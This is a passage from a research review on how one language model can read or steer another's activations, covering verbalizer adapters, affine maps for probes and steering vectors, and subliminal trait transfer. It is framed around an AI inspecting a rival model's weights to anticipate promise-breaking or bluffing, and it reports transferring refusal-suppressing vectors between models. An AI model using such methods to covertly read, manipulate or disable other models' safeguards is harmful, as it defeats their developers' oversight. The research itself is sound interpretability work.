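In the second task, input ablation, the target model received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict what the target would answer if the hint were removed. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time, while Llama predicted Qwen's answers correctly 58.1% of the time. When Llama was the target, Llama was correct 63.8% of the time and Qwen 56.7%.

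Shared activation coordinates can't explain this advantage, because the explainer received only text, not a vector from the target. A simpler explanation is that the explainer started as a copy of the target. It could work out its own answer to the question without the hint and report that, whereas Llama had to learn Qwen's habits and mistakes from about 12,600 examples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a similar point about earlier work by Binder and colleagues, who found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model that had learned from the same information. They noted that the first model could be simulating itself.

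An AI that holds a rival's weights has little use for this advantage, because it can delete the hint and run the rival, or carry out the patching experiment itself. An explainer's prediction would only save computing time and would be less reliable than the actual result. The advantage could be useful to an AI that has a relative of the rival but can't run the rival itself. However, neither task included a relative as an explainer, so it is unclear how much of the advantage a relative would have.

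Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a smaller advantage in the explanations that models write for their own answers. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. If these predictions are right a fraction a₁ of the time with the explanation and a₀ without it, the score is

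(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

which is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 87% gives a score of 35%.

Mayne and colleagues scored models' explanations of their own answers, and the average scores for five model families ranged from 30.2% to 35.9%. When they replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the other model's explanation was nearly as useful. They deliberately left out explainers from the same family, so their results don't show whether a related model's explanations are more useful than an unrelated model's.

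### Introspection or shared coordinates

Researchers disagree about whether results like these show that models can introspect. Barez and colleagues cite findings that models sometimes notice when researchers have added a concept to their activations. They also cite Song and colleagues, who found that models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their outputs are) no better than they predict other models'. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on some tasks but not reliable.

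Singh and colleagues argue that some apparent successes don't require access to internal states. In one earlier experiment, a model saw example sentences with labels calculated from its own activations, then had to label new sentences. They found that a simple classifier could do this equally well using only the embeddings of the input words. In another test, researchers asked four open models whether someone had changed their activations directly. The models often answered yes when the researchers had only used the prompt to push them towards a concept. The models may have detected something unusual without being able to tell what had caused it.

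Singh and colleagues' deeper objection is that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. A model uses its activations for everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They reserve the term for a model that represents facts about its own internal states, such as "I guessed that answer", and accurate reports alone can't show that a model does this.

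The feature-description results of Li and colleagues don't meet this standard, and the researchers offer a simpler explanation. They found that explainers whose activations were more similar to the target's generally described its features better. A vector from the target has a similar meaning in a close relative's activation space, so the relative can reuse much of how it processes its own activations, though it still has to learn to put the meaning into words. Even the "self-explaining" model was not strictly explaining itself, because the researchers fine-tuned the explainer, which started as a copy of the target, and left the target unchanged.

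Shared coordinates are enough for a model reading a rival, because it only needs accurate descriptions of the rival, whether or not producing them involves self-awareness. Shared coordinates are also more useful for reading a related model than introspection would be. They apply to any model that uses them, whereas an ability to monitor one's own states might not work on another model, however similar.

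This explanation is consistent with a verbalizer failing on the heavily trained Qwen2.5-Coder. It also predicts that any map that aligns the two sets of coordinates would help an unrelated model. Linear maps can already transfer some probes and steering vectors between models, but a verbalizer needs a map that preserves enough information to answer open-ended questions.

### Training an unrelated model to read

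Early attempts to train one model to explain another's activations mostly failed. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained Ministral-8B to answer questions about Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A verbalizer made from Llama itself was right 41% to 84% of the time, depending on the type of question, while Ministral was right 0% to 20% of the time. Ministral received the activations without a separate translation step, so it had to learn Llama's coordinates while it learned to answer questions.

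*Universal Activation Verbalizer* separates these two jobs. It uses an adapter, a small network that turns one activation vector from the target into 64 vectors, which go into the reader's prompt in place of word embeddings. In the first stage, the reader's weights stay fixed while the adapter learns, from about 469,000 short texts, to make the reader reproduce the text that the target was processing. In the second stage, the adapter and a LoRA change to the reader train together on about 951,000 questions and answers, with questions such as "What was this person's profession?"

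With this training, unrelated models read Llama-3.1-8B about as well as it read itself:

| Reader of Llama-3.1-8B's activations | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with the correct one, and BERTScore compares their meanings. Llama's lead over Qwen3-4B was small, and only the difference in ROUGE-L was clearly statistically significant. When the target was Gemma-3-4B, neither measure showed a clear difference between Gemma reading itself and Qwen3-4B reading it. The largest Qwen model scored slightly higher on Llama than Llama did on itself, though the researchers report no significance test for that comparison.

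This fits the view that a reader's capability can make up for its being unrelated to the model it reads. When Llama read its own activations without an adapter, using the method of Karvonen and colleagues, it scored 0.273 and 0.362, about the same as Qwen3-4B with an adapter. This is evidence against the objection that the newly trained adapter through which Llama also read itself hid the benefit of working in its own coordinates.

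The gap was probably so much larger in the experiment by Li and colleagues because their unrelated explainers used a single matrix as a projection and saw only SAE features before being tested on full activations. The adapters had more capacity and trained on full activations from the start. If so, being related to the model it explains mostly saves an explainer the work of aligning the two models.

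That work takes little compute by the standards of AI developers. Training an adapter and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reader for a 12-billion-parameter target took 2.7 GPU-hours per pass through the data in the first stage and 11.6 in the second. The maximum number of passes would take about 160 GPU-hours in total. Training the 12-billion-parameter model to read itself took more than twice as long per pass, because the reader was larger. But each layer of each target needs its own adapter.

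The researchers moved a Qwen reader from Qwen's activations to Llama's by training only a new adapter. It scored 0.257 and 0.346, a little below the 0.274 and 0.369 it reached with full training.

The advantage of self-reading also varied by task, a difference obscured in the average scores. It was most consistent when the questions asked for specific facts, while results for classifications and summaries were mixed. Specific facts were hard to recover even without a mismatch between models. When Qwen3-4B read itself, two AI judges found that 64% to 70% of its answers to factual questions were at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% were for details, such as a rival's secret price limit.

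### Reading the text or reading the model

These scores may exaggerate how much any verbalizer learns about the target. A verbalizer could recover the input text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge rather than the target's. Recovering the text would not help an AI that has a rival's weights, because that AI chose the text itself.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this objection. They first gave Llama the original text and the question, with no activations. It was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the trained verbalizer. They then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the target's activations and gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy matched the verbalizer on most of the six question types.

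The objection applies strongly to the *Universal Activation Verbalizer* results. The first stage of training teaches the adapter to recover the text, and all the test questions are about what the text says. The results therefore show that an unrelated model can learn to extract the content of a text from another model's activations, but not that it can find out what the other model knows or intends.

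This problem affects the feature descriptions less, because an SAE feature doesn't come from a single input text that the explainer could recover. But unrelated models also came closest to the target on SAE features, so the large gap on full activations could partly reflect how well each explainer recovered the text.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether verbalizers can report what a target model has learned. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on biographies of invented people, including their countries, favourite foods and favourite games. In the strictest version, these details were invented too. The researchers confirmed that the target had learned them, but a verbalizer from the same base model named none of them correctly. In another version, the details were real foods and countries, shuffled so that they no longer fitted the people's names. The verbalizer's answers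 then matched the details that would have suited the names more often than the ones the target had learned.

The opposite experiment also gave misleading results. When the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target hadn't, it answered 12% to 45% of the questions about them correctly, although the target's activations couldn't have contained the answers. The researchers conclude that the verbalizer was reporting its own knowledge. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

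Familiarity can also mislead a related reader because a verbalizer that only describes its own knowledge will usually seem accurate. For example, if both AIs inherited from the same base model the assumption that sellers usually accept 10% below the asking price, a verbalizer could report this as the rival's plan even after the rival's developer had trained it to hold out for more.

These failures seem to conflict with the experiments in which verbalizers named a secret word that fine-tuning had added. But unlike those words, a fact about one person may become active only when a question requires it. The biography experiments also used activations from the first 15 of the target's 32 layers, and the target may retrieve such facts in later layers.

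Barez and colleagues also cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents had to predict how models would behave in altered situations. Tools that read activations gave the agents no advantage over reading transcripts. An AI reading a rival's weights would want to make this kind of prediction, for example about whether the rival would still keep a promise if the penalty for breaking it disappeared.

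The secret-word models would be a good test of whether being related matters for more than recovering text. Researchers could train an adapter that lets Qwen read a base Llama model, then use it unchanged on copies of Llama that were each fine-tuned with a different secret word. If Qwen named the words about as often as a verbalizer made from Llama, being related would add little even for reading what fine-tuning had changed. None of these studies ran that comparison.

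## What translation between unrelated models costs and preserves

An AI that can't use its probes and steering vectors directly on an unrelated model can try to translate them. It fits a map between the two models' activations once, then uses the map to translate each tool. If the translated tools work as well as tools built inside the other model, a shared ancestor would save the AI only the work of fitting the map.

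### Fitting a map on ordinary text

Call the reader A and the rival B. The reader runs both models on the same texts and records one activation vector from each, for example at the last token. An affine map predicts B's activations from A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here M is a matrix and b is a fixed offset. Unlike the rotations that McCann fitted between siblings, M can stretch some directions and shrink others. It can also connect models of different widths. Ridge regression chooses M and b to minimise

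Σₓ ‖h_B(x) − M h_A(x) − b‖² + λ‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the texts x. The second term penalises large entries in M, which stops the map from fitting accidents in a limited sample. Nobody has to label the texts.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted such maps between three models from different developers, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran 6,400 neutral sentences through each model, once in full and once cut in half, and recorded activations from a little before the middle of the network. Once they had the activations, they could fit the maps on an ordinary processor.

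### Two transfer laws

A steering vector δ is a change in activations. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the prediction for B moves from M h_A + b to M h_A + Mδ + b. The offset cancels, so the steering vector for B is

δ_B = M_{A→B} δ_A

A probe w turns an activation into a score, wᵀh_A. To use it on B, the reader has to express B's activations in A's coordinates, which takes a second map fitted in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ M_{B→A} h_B + b′. Substituting this into the score gives

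w_Aᵀh_A ≈ (M_{B→A}ᵀ w_A)ᵀ h_B + constant

The constant shifts every score equally and doesn't affect their ranking. The probe for B is therefore

w_B = M_{B→A}ᵀ w_A

Suppose B's activations are the same as A's except that the first coordinate is ten times larger. The activation (3, 4) in A becomes (30, 4) in B. The probe (1, 1) scores 7 in A. The probe law turns this probe into (0.1, 1), which also scores 7 in B. Translating the probe as if it were a steering vector would give (10, 1), which scores 304 instead of 7. If B were a pure rotation of A, the two laws would agree, because a rotation's transpose is its inverse.

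When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma with the probe law, the probes reached 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes, compared with at most 17% with the steering law.

### Probes survive better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker tested all six ordered pairs of the three models on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, which makes 12 cases. They compared each carried tool with one built in the target model itself. For steering, they adjusted the strength so that both vectors disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

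Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the target vector's effect, and in 11 of the 12 cases they kept a smaller share than the probe did. The researchers decided before the experiment to call a tool strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, nine cases were inconclusive. In one, the models shared the probe but not the steering vector, and in two they shared both.

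The gap between probing and steering may be smaller than it looks. The target models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. That close to the maximum, a carried probe can lose a third of its ability to separate the two classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by separation instead, carried probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine of the 12 cases. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so they are not independent.

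Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

This pattern helps an AI that mainly wants to read its rival, because reading relies on probes. The AI would still want to steer the rival to confirm that a direction affects behaviour. It should judge the result by the behaviour, because comparing directions alone can rule out vectors that work. Sentiment vectors carried into Gemma steered it about 70% as strongly as its own sentiment vector, even though their cosine similarity with that vector was about zero or slightly below.

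### The texts behind the map

A much larger experiment suggests that the choice of texts matters more than whether the models are related. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted maps between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In 92 of the pairs, the two models come from different families. The researchers carried over a steering vector for refusal, a direction that picks out correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and a sentiment probe. The first three columns show how much of the improvement from the target's own tool the carried tool achieved:

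| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, ARC | Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

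The target's own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, where guessing would give 50%. A negative number means the transferred tool did worse than the model's ordinary answers. Random directions produced at most 1% of the refusal effect.

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to close the gap. With such requests included, recovery averaged 102% both within and across model families, so being related made no difference on this test.

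The training texts matter because a map fitted by ridge regression can learn only about directions along which those texts vary. If s is the total squared variation of the texts along one of their main directions of variation, and λ is the ridge penalty, the map keeps about s/(s + λ) of that direction. It keeps 90% when s is nine times λ, but only 10% when s is a ninth of λ. Armstrong and colleagues used this relationship to derive a coverage score that requires no labels, and the score tracked how well tools transferred in more than 16,000 runs.

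A map can lack coverage even when its data is on the right topic. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, a science test, yet the map carried over little of the ARC tool. That tool takes a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted only on questions.

A map fitted on encyclopedia articles might translate representations of grammar well but those of promise-breaking badly. The reading model would have to add to the fitting data scenes in which a negotiator could gain by breaking a promise. It could do this without knowing in advance which promises the other model would break, but the data would still miss unanticipated situations, such as an unknown trigger phrase.

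Some experiments suggest that model family matters. In some results from *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), a vector from a small Llama suppressed refusal far more often in larger Llamas than in Qwen models, and success depended heavily on how the researchers matched layers. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a study by Syed in which a misalignment direction transferred between families changed behaviour about as much as random directions. Poor coverage might explain such failures, but nobody has shown that it does.

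Translation also isn't always worth the effort. Anyone with the harmful and harmless requests can build a refusal direction directly in the target model. Translation helped more with correctness and sentiment, where the translated tools outperformed anything the researchers could build from the target's unlabelled activations. Labels for promise-breaking would be particularly hard to get from the rival, because the reader would have to catch the rival breaking promises.

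### Relatives of different sizes

Several well-known results on translation come from related models of different sizes, so they provide little evidence about unrelated models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used three such pairs: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. The models in each pair share a tokenizer and training data. The researchers ran the first layers of one model, translated the activations, and used the other model to finish the prediction. They compared the resulting loss with the second model's usual loss.

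Stitching a larger model into a smaller one raised the loss by 8% to 17%, and stitching a smaller one into a larger one raised it by 11% to 39%. The small-into-large combination never did better than the small model alone, apparently because the larger model's later layers couldn't make up for what the small model had failed to represent. A linear map can't add dimensions, so anything translated from Gemma-2-2B occupies only part of the wider activation space of Gemma-2-9B.

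This may be one reason SAEs transferred poorly. For the Gemma pair, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. A transferred SAE was still a good starting point for training an accurate new one, and for the Pythia pair it cut the computation needed by 30% to 50%. Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors that make a model reply in another language. These worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others.

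*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposed that an affine map connects any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. The test used the same two sizes of Gemma-2 and a map trained on ten million tokens. After translation in either direction, vectors that suppress refusal had about the same effect as vectors made in the target model, though each measurement averaged only 15 responses.

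Bello and colleagues added the map's offset b to the steering vector, although the derivation above shows that it should cancel. Adding it shifts every carried vector by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the vector is for. Chen and colleagues left the offset out. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) also left it out in *PRISM*, where they carried directions for unsafe tool use between different sizes of Llama, Qwen and Ministral models.

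### Translating labels and words

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) tested unrelated models. They used an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, whose roughly 16,000 features already had written labels, to search GPT-2, three Qwen2.5 models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted each map between models on 500,000 shared passages, and a Procrustes rotation worked best overall.

One test checked whether the translated feature ranked the right passages highest for each of 100 features. The average precision was between 0.36 and 0.49, against 0.046 for random rankings. Another test measured how well each of 454 Llama features with reliable descriptions could be found from texts about its concept. The score was 0.97, where 1 means the correct feature always came first. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.03, barely above the 0.015 expected by chance.

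Steering with translated features worked unevenly. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, it produced about 24% of the possible increase in text about the chosen concept, compared with less than 2% for random directions. Steering several layers of Llama at once produced 85%. These results suggest that a reader can find well-defined concepts in an unrelated model quite reliably but has more difficulty controlling them.

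Murphy and Brostow used their rotated word directions to test steering in more detail. Pushing a model towards "violin" should also raise "cello" more than "tractor". They measured the rotated directions' side effects on 2,499 other words and compared them with the side effects of the receiving model's own direction. Across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, the rank correlation averaged 0.78 halfway through the network and 0.72 in late layers. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, while a rotation fitted on shuffled words scored about zero.

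Much of this agreement exists before any of the networks' layers are applied. A linear map fitted only on the vectors each model uses to choose output words scored 0.68. The test also covered only single-token words, in models without chat training, so it doesn't show whether a tendency to keep promises would translate.

### What the reader has to have

Besides running both models on the same texts, the reader has to match up their tokens. Two tokenizers can split a sentence at different points. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared only the last token of each text, and Puri and colleagues kept each feature's highest value over a whole passage. Both methods lose detail a reader might want, such as the word at which a rival decided to bluff.

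Each pair of layers needs its own map, and choosing the pair takes some searching because the best match isn't always at the same relative depth. Bonás and colleagues used layer 26 of 32 in the smaller Llama and layer 78 of 80 in the larger one.

The number of texts needed varied widely. Armstrong and colleagues used 5,400 ordinary questions and a few dozen relevant prompts, but Puri and colleagues' Procrustes maps outperformed every other method only at 50,000 passages. Processing 50,000 passages is still a small job for an AI that can already run its rival, and probably a much smaller one than training the verbalizer adapters that let Qwen read Llama.

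A reader can also avoid fitting a map. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each activation by its angles to the activations for a few hundred reference texts:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

Every model processes the same reference texts a₁ to a_k, so a probe trained on one model's list of angles can be used on another's. On average, probes transferred this way kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. That average includes both related and unrelated models, so it doesn't show how well probes transfer between unrelated models alone.

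### What gets lost

Some probes transfer much worse than average. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, probes for the correct answer had an AUROC of 89.1 within a model but 72.5 after Bakker and Louizos transferred them to other models, even though a probe trained on the target model could easily read the correct answer. A reader with only the transferred probe could wrongly conclude that the target model doesn't represent the property.

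Meaning seems to transfer less reliably than grammar. Chen and colleagues found that features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred consistently between the GPT-2 models, but features for subject matter tended to transfer either well or badly. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports a similar limit for whole activations. Between its three left-to-right models, the closest match to a translated activation was the correct one 45% to 50% of the time. But the paper concludes that injecting such activations into another model while it generates text does not transfer their meaning.

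Translation preserves even less between models trained very differently. When Murphy and Brostow used rotations to carry directions between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text, the rotated directions had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

Translation also starts from what the reader has found in itself. If a rival has learned a negotiating trick that the reader lacks, the reader has no direction to carry over. Any trace of the trick would be in the part of the rival's activations that the map fails to predict:

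h_B − (M h_A + b)

For the texts on truthfulness and sentiment, that remainder was more than half of the variance. Much of it may be irrelevant, but the reader would have to study it with new tools, such as an SAE trained on the rival.

The success rates also leave out target models whose own tool didn't work. Armstrong and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful requests. That is reasonable when testing translation, but a reader can't exclude the rival it needs to read. If no single direction in the rival controls whether it keeps promises, even a perfect map won't give the reader a steering vector that controls this.

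## Which shared ingredient matters most: starting weights, data or architecture

When an AI reads a related model's weights, the amount of translation work it saves probably depends on what the two models share. Most comparisons can't show which shared ingredient matters, because unrelated models such as Qwen and Llama differ in starting weights, data and architecture all at once.

The most thorough experiments that change one ingredient at a time come from research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from text the other wrote, even though the text seems unrelated to those traits. Because these experiments test whether a model can learn from another's outputs rather than interpret its weights, they are only indirect evidence about how readable weights are.

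### A trait hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2025. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a trait, for example with a system prompt saying it loves owls. The teacher writes thousands of number sequences, and the researchers discard any that contain anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the word "owl" during fine-tuning, but it comes to share the teacher's preference.

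Other traits can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students to match the teachers' predictions on number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others.

Early results suggested that the two models had to be related. Cloud and colleagues could not pass the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and Dubiński and colleagues could not pass a letter-counting skill from a Qwen3.6 model to Nemotron-3-Nano, a model from another developer. Dubiński's team trained the Qwen model to count letters and collected its answers to unrelated instructions. Training on these answers raised a fresh copy of Qwen from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy at letter counting. Nemotron reached only 9.5%, against 9.3% for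 a control trained on an ordinary Qwen's answers. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

### Why a shared start should help

Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student now takes one gradient step towards matching the teacher's output on some input. Let J be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, and with a squared-error loss the student's step is

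s = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher:

Δᵀs = η‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the input, and it leads towards the teacher whenever the trait affects the output.

In an invented example, a teacher and a student model each have two weights, which all start at 0. The first weight sets how much the model likes owls, and the sum of the two weights is its output on number prompts. Training the teacher to like owls raises its first weight to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. When the student is trained to match that output, gradient descent raises both of its weights to 0.5, so it now likes owls half as much as the teacher.

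A separately trained student might have a number output equal to the second weight minus the first. Matching the teacher would then lower its first weight to −0.5, so it would come to dislike owls. More generally, let Δ′ be the change that would give this student the trait, and J′ its own matrix. Leaving aside the ordinary differences between the two base models, the inner product becomes

η(J′Δ′)·(JΔ)

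which can be positive, zero or negative. JΔ and J′Δ′ are the trait's side effects on unrelated outputs, so transfer requires the trait to have similar side effects in both models. A shared start guarantees this for a small change. Without one, transfer is still possible but nothing guarantees it.

The guarantee covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it may fail over a whole training run, once the teacher has moved far from its starting weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) identifies the same gap.

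The prediction holds up well in small image networks. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a set-up from Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher learned to classify handwritten digits, and a student learned only to copy the teacher's extra, meaningless outputs on random noise. The student still became able to classify digits, but only if it shared the teacher's starting weights.

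### Changing one ingredient at a time

Tang and colleagues tested which shared ingredients language models need. They fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, then trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number sequences. Control students trained on numbers from the unmodified base model.

Some published Pythia runs were supposed to have different starting weights but the same data order. The researchers found that these runs had switched back to the original starting weights after one step, so they trained new runs before making the comparison.

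They counted a student as a success if it was more likely to name the animal than every control for the same pair of models. By chance, the share of successes would rarely exceed 2% to 6%, depending on the row. The last column gives the median gain over the matching control, in percentage points, for successful students only.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Successful students | Median gain |
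|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same start, different text collection | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different start, same text collection | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Across sizes and families** | | |
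| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is well above chance in every row, so it does not require a shared start, data order, text collection, size or architecture. But sharing any one of these helps much less than sharing the finished model. For the dog preference in Pythia, averaged over all students, the gain was 38 points higher with the same model than with only the same start. With only the same start, it was 7 points higher than with neither the same start nor the same data order. Sharing only the data order made no detectable difference.

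Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the same architecture, starting weights, data and data order, but on eight chips instead of 32. Transfer between the rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models that shared starting weights but saw the data in different orders. Tiny numerical differences had apparently grown during training, much as Kwok and colleagues found when they changed a single weight. A developer who copied a rival's recipe, including the random seed, could therefore still end up with a model that showed only this level of transfer with the rival's.

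The effect of sharing starting weights differed between the Pythia and OLMo model families. In OLMo, sharing the text collection worked at least as well as sharing starting weights, and none of the differences between the three mismatched conditions was statistically significant. This may be because the Pythia models with shared starting weights were also trained on the same text in a different order, while the OLMo ones were trained on different text. Shared starting weights may help only if the two models don't diverge too much during later training.

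Architecture is harder to isolate, because models of different shapes can't have the same starting weights. The closest comparison covers only the dog preference. Among Pythia-160M models that differed in starting weights and data order, 14% of students succeeded, with a median gain of 5.6 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which also differ in architecture, size and training text, the success rate was also 14%, but the median gain was 2.5 points. The experiments used somewhat different training settings, so the smaller median gain may not be due to architecture.

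These are small models with one-word preferences. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

Same-model pairs lost their advantage when Tang and colleagues used soft labels, training each student to match its teacher's probabilities on ordinary text that the student had written. In the four Pythia conditions, every student beat its control, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears also passed between models of different sizes and families in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of those 30, the student's preference increased more with the other model's teacher than with a teacher made from the student's own base model.

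Being related probably matters less here because the probabilities reveal the trait in a vocabulary that both models share. A teacher that favors bears gives the token "bear" extra probability even in text about something else. To test this, the researchers limited the comparison to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 animal names, and transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, but almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, so being related seems to help mainly with traces of the trait that aren't already visible in words.

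### What the student picks up

Part of the trace in the number sequences can be simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues removed any pattern in the order by replacing each number with a random draw from those frequencies. The new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose how training on such numbers could transmit a trait. They measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's average activations, and how training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. Adding the student's shift to the untrained model as a steering vector made it favour cats, and undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. When they removed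 the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred.

On this account, a steering vector that makes a model talk more about cats also has accidental side effects, such as making some numbers slightly more common. A student that learns to reproduce those side effects acquires the whole vector, including the tendency to talk about cats. This doesn't work when the student is an unrelated model, because its vector for cats has different side effects.

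Blank and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B on ten traits. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and checked whether this made it better at predicting number sequences written under that trait. Steering helped most reliably when the same model had written the numbers. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. When the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo predicted each other's numbers, steering helped in every case.

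*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) provides further evidence that accidental associations carry the trait. Adding identical random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student strengthened transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. The noise should have weakened transfer if the numbers reflected real associations, such as cats having nine lives.

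A single steering vector probably doesn't explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate a small random network, a task no model could have seen before. Its student explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, and the best steering vector they could train explained 39%. On inputs between the training inputs, the student still explained 29%, but the vector explained only 11%. Hadley and Gultepe found that students resembled a steering vector when their teachers were steered, but not when their teachers were prompted. Hadley and Gultepe built their vector from questions about the animal, while Blank and colleagues built theirs from the trait prompt itself, which may explain some of the disagreement.

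### Is transfer a fair stand-in for readability?

A student in these experiments never inspects the teacher's weights, and it may be unable to report what it has learned. Still, transfer depends on whether changing a feature has the same consequences in both models, which also matters for reading another model's weights. If it does, an AI could look for a change to itself that would make it write what its rival writes, and learn something about the rival from that change.

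Transfer doesn't depend on coordinates, however. If a student were an exactly rotated copy of the teacher's base, the trait would have the same side effects in both, J′Δ′ = JΔ, and plain gradient descent would transfer it in full. Yet an unrotated probe would fail on that student. Transfer is therefore closer to a test of what two models share after someone has fitted a rotation between them. (With Adam, which Tang and colleagues mostly used, this is only approximately true, because Adam treats each weight separately.)

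The weak transfer between Pythia siblings therefore suggests that they differ by more than a rotation, but it probably exaggerates how hard they are to read. Training pushes siblings to represent dogs in similar ways, but it doesn't push them to let a liking for dogs affect the random numbers they generate in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that siblings' features matched almost as well as features from two SAEs trained on one model, whereas the median gain in transfer fell from 35.3 points to 0.8.

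A lack of transfer can also have causes unrelated to similarity. Early in pretraining, Pythia-160M only weakly passed a preference to an exact copy of itself, although the teachers had learned the preference almost perfectly. Any interpretability tool built for one of those copies would have worked on the other. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In the soft-label experiments, Pythia-160M passed the bear preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

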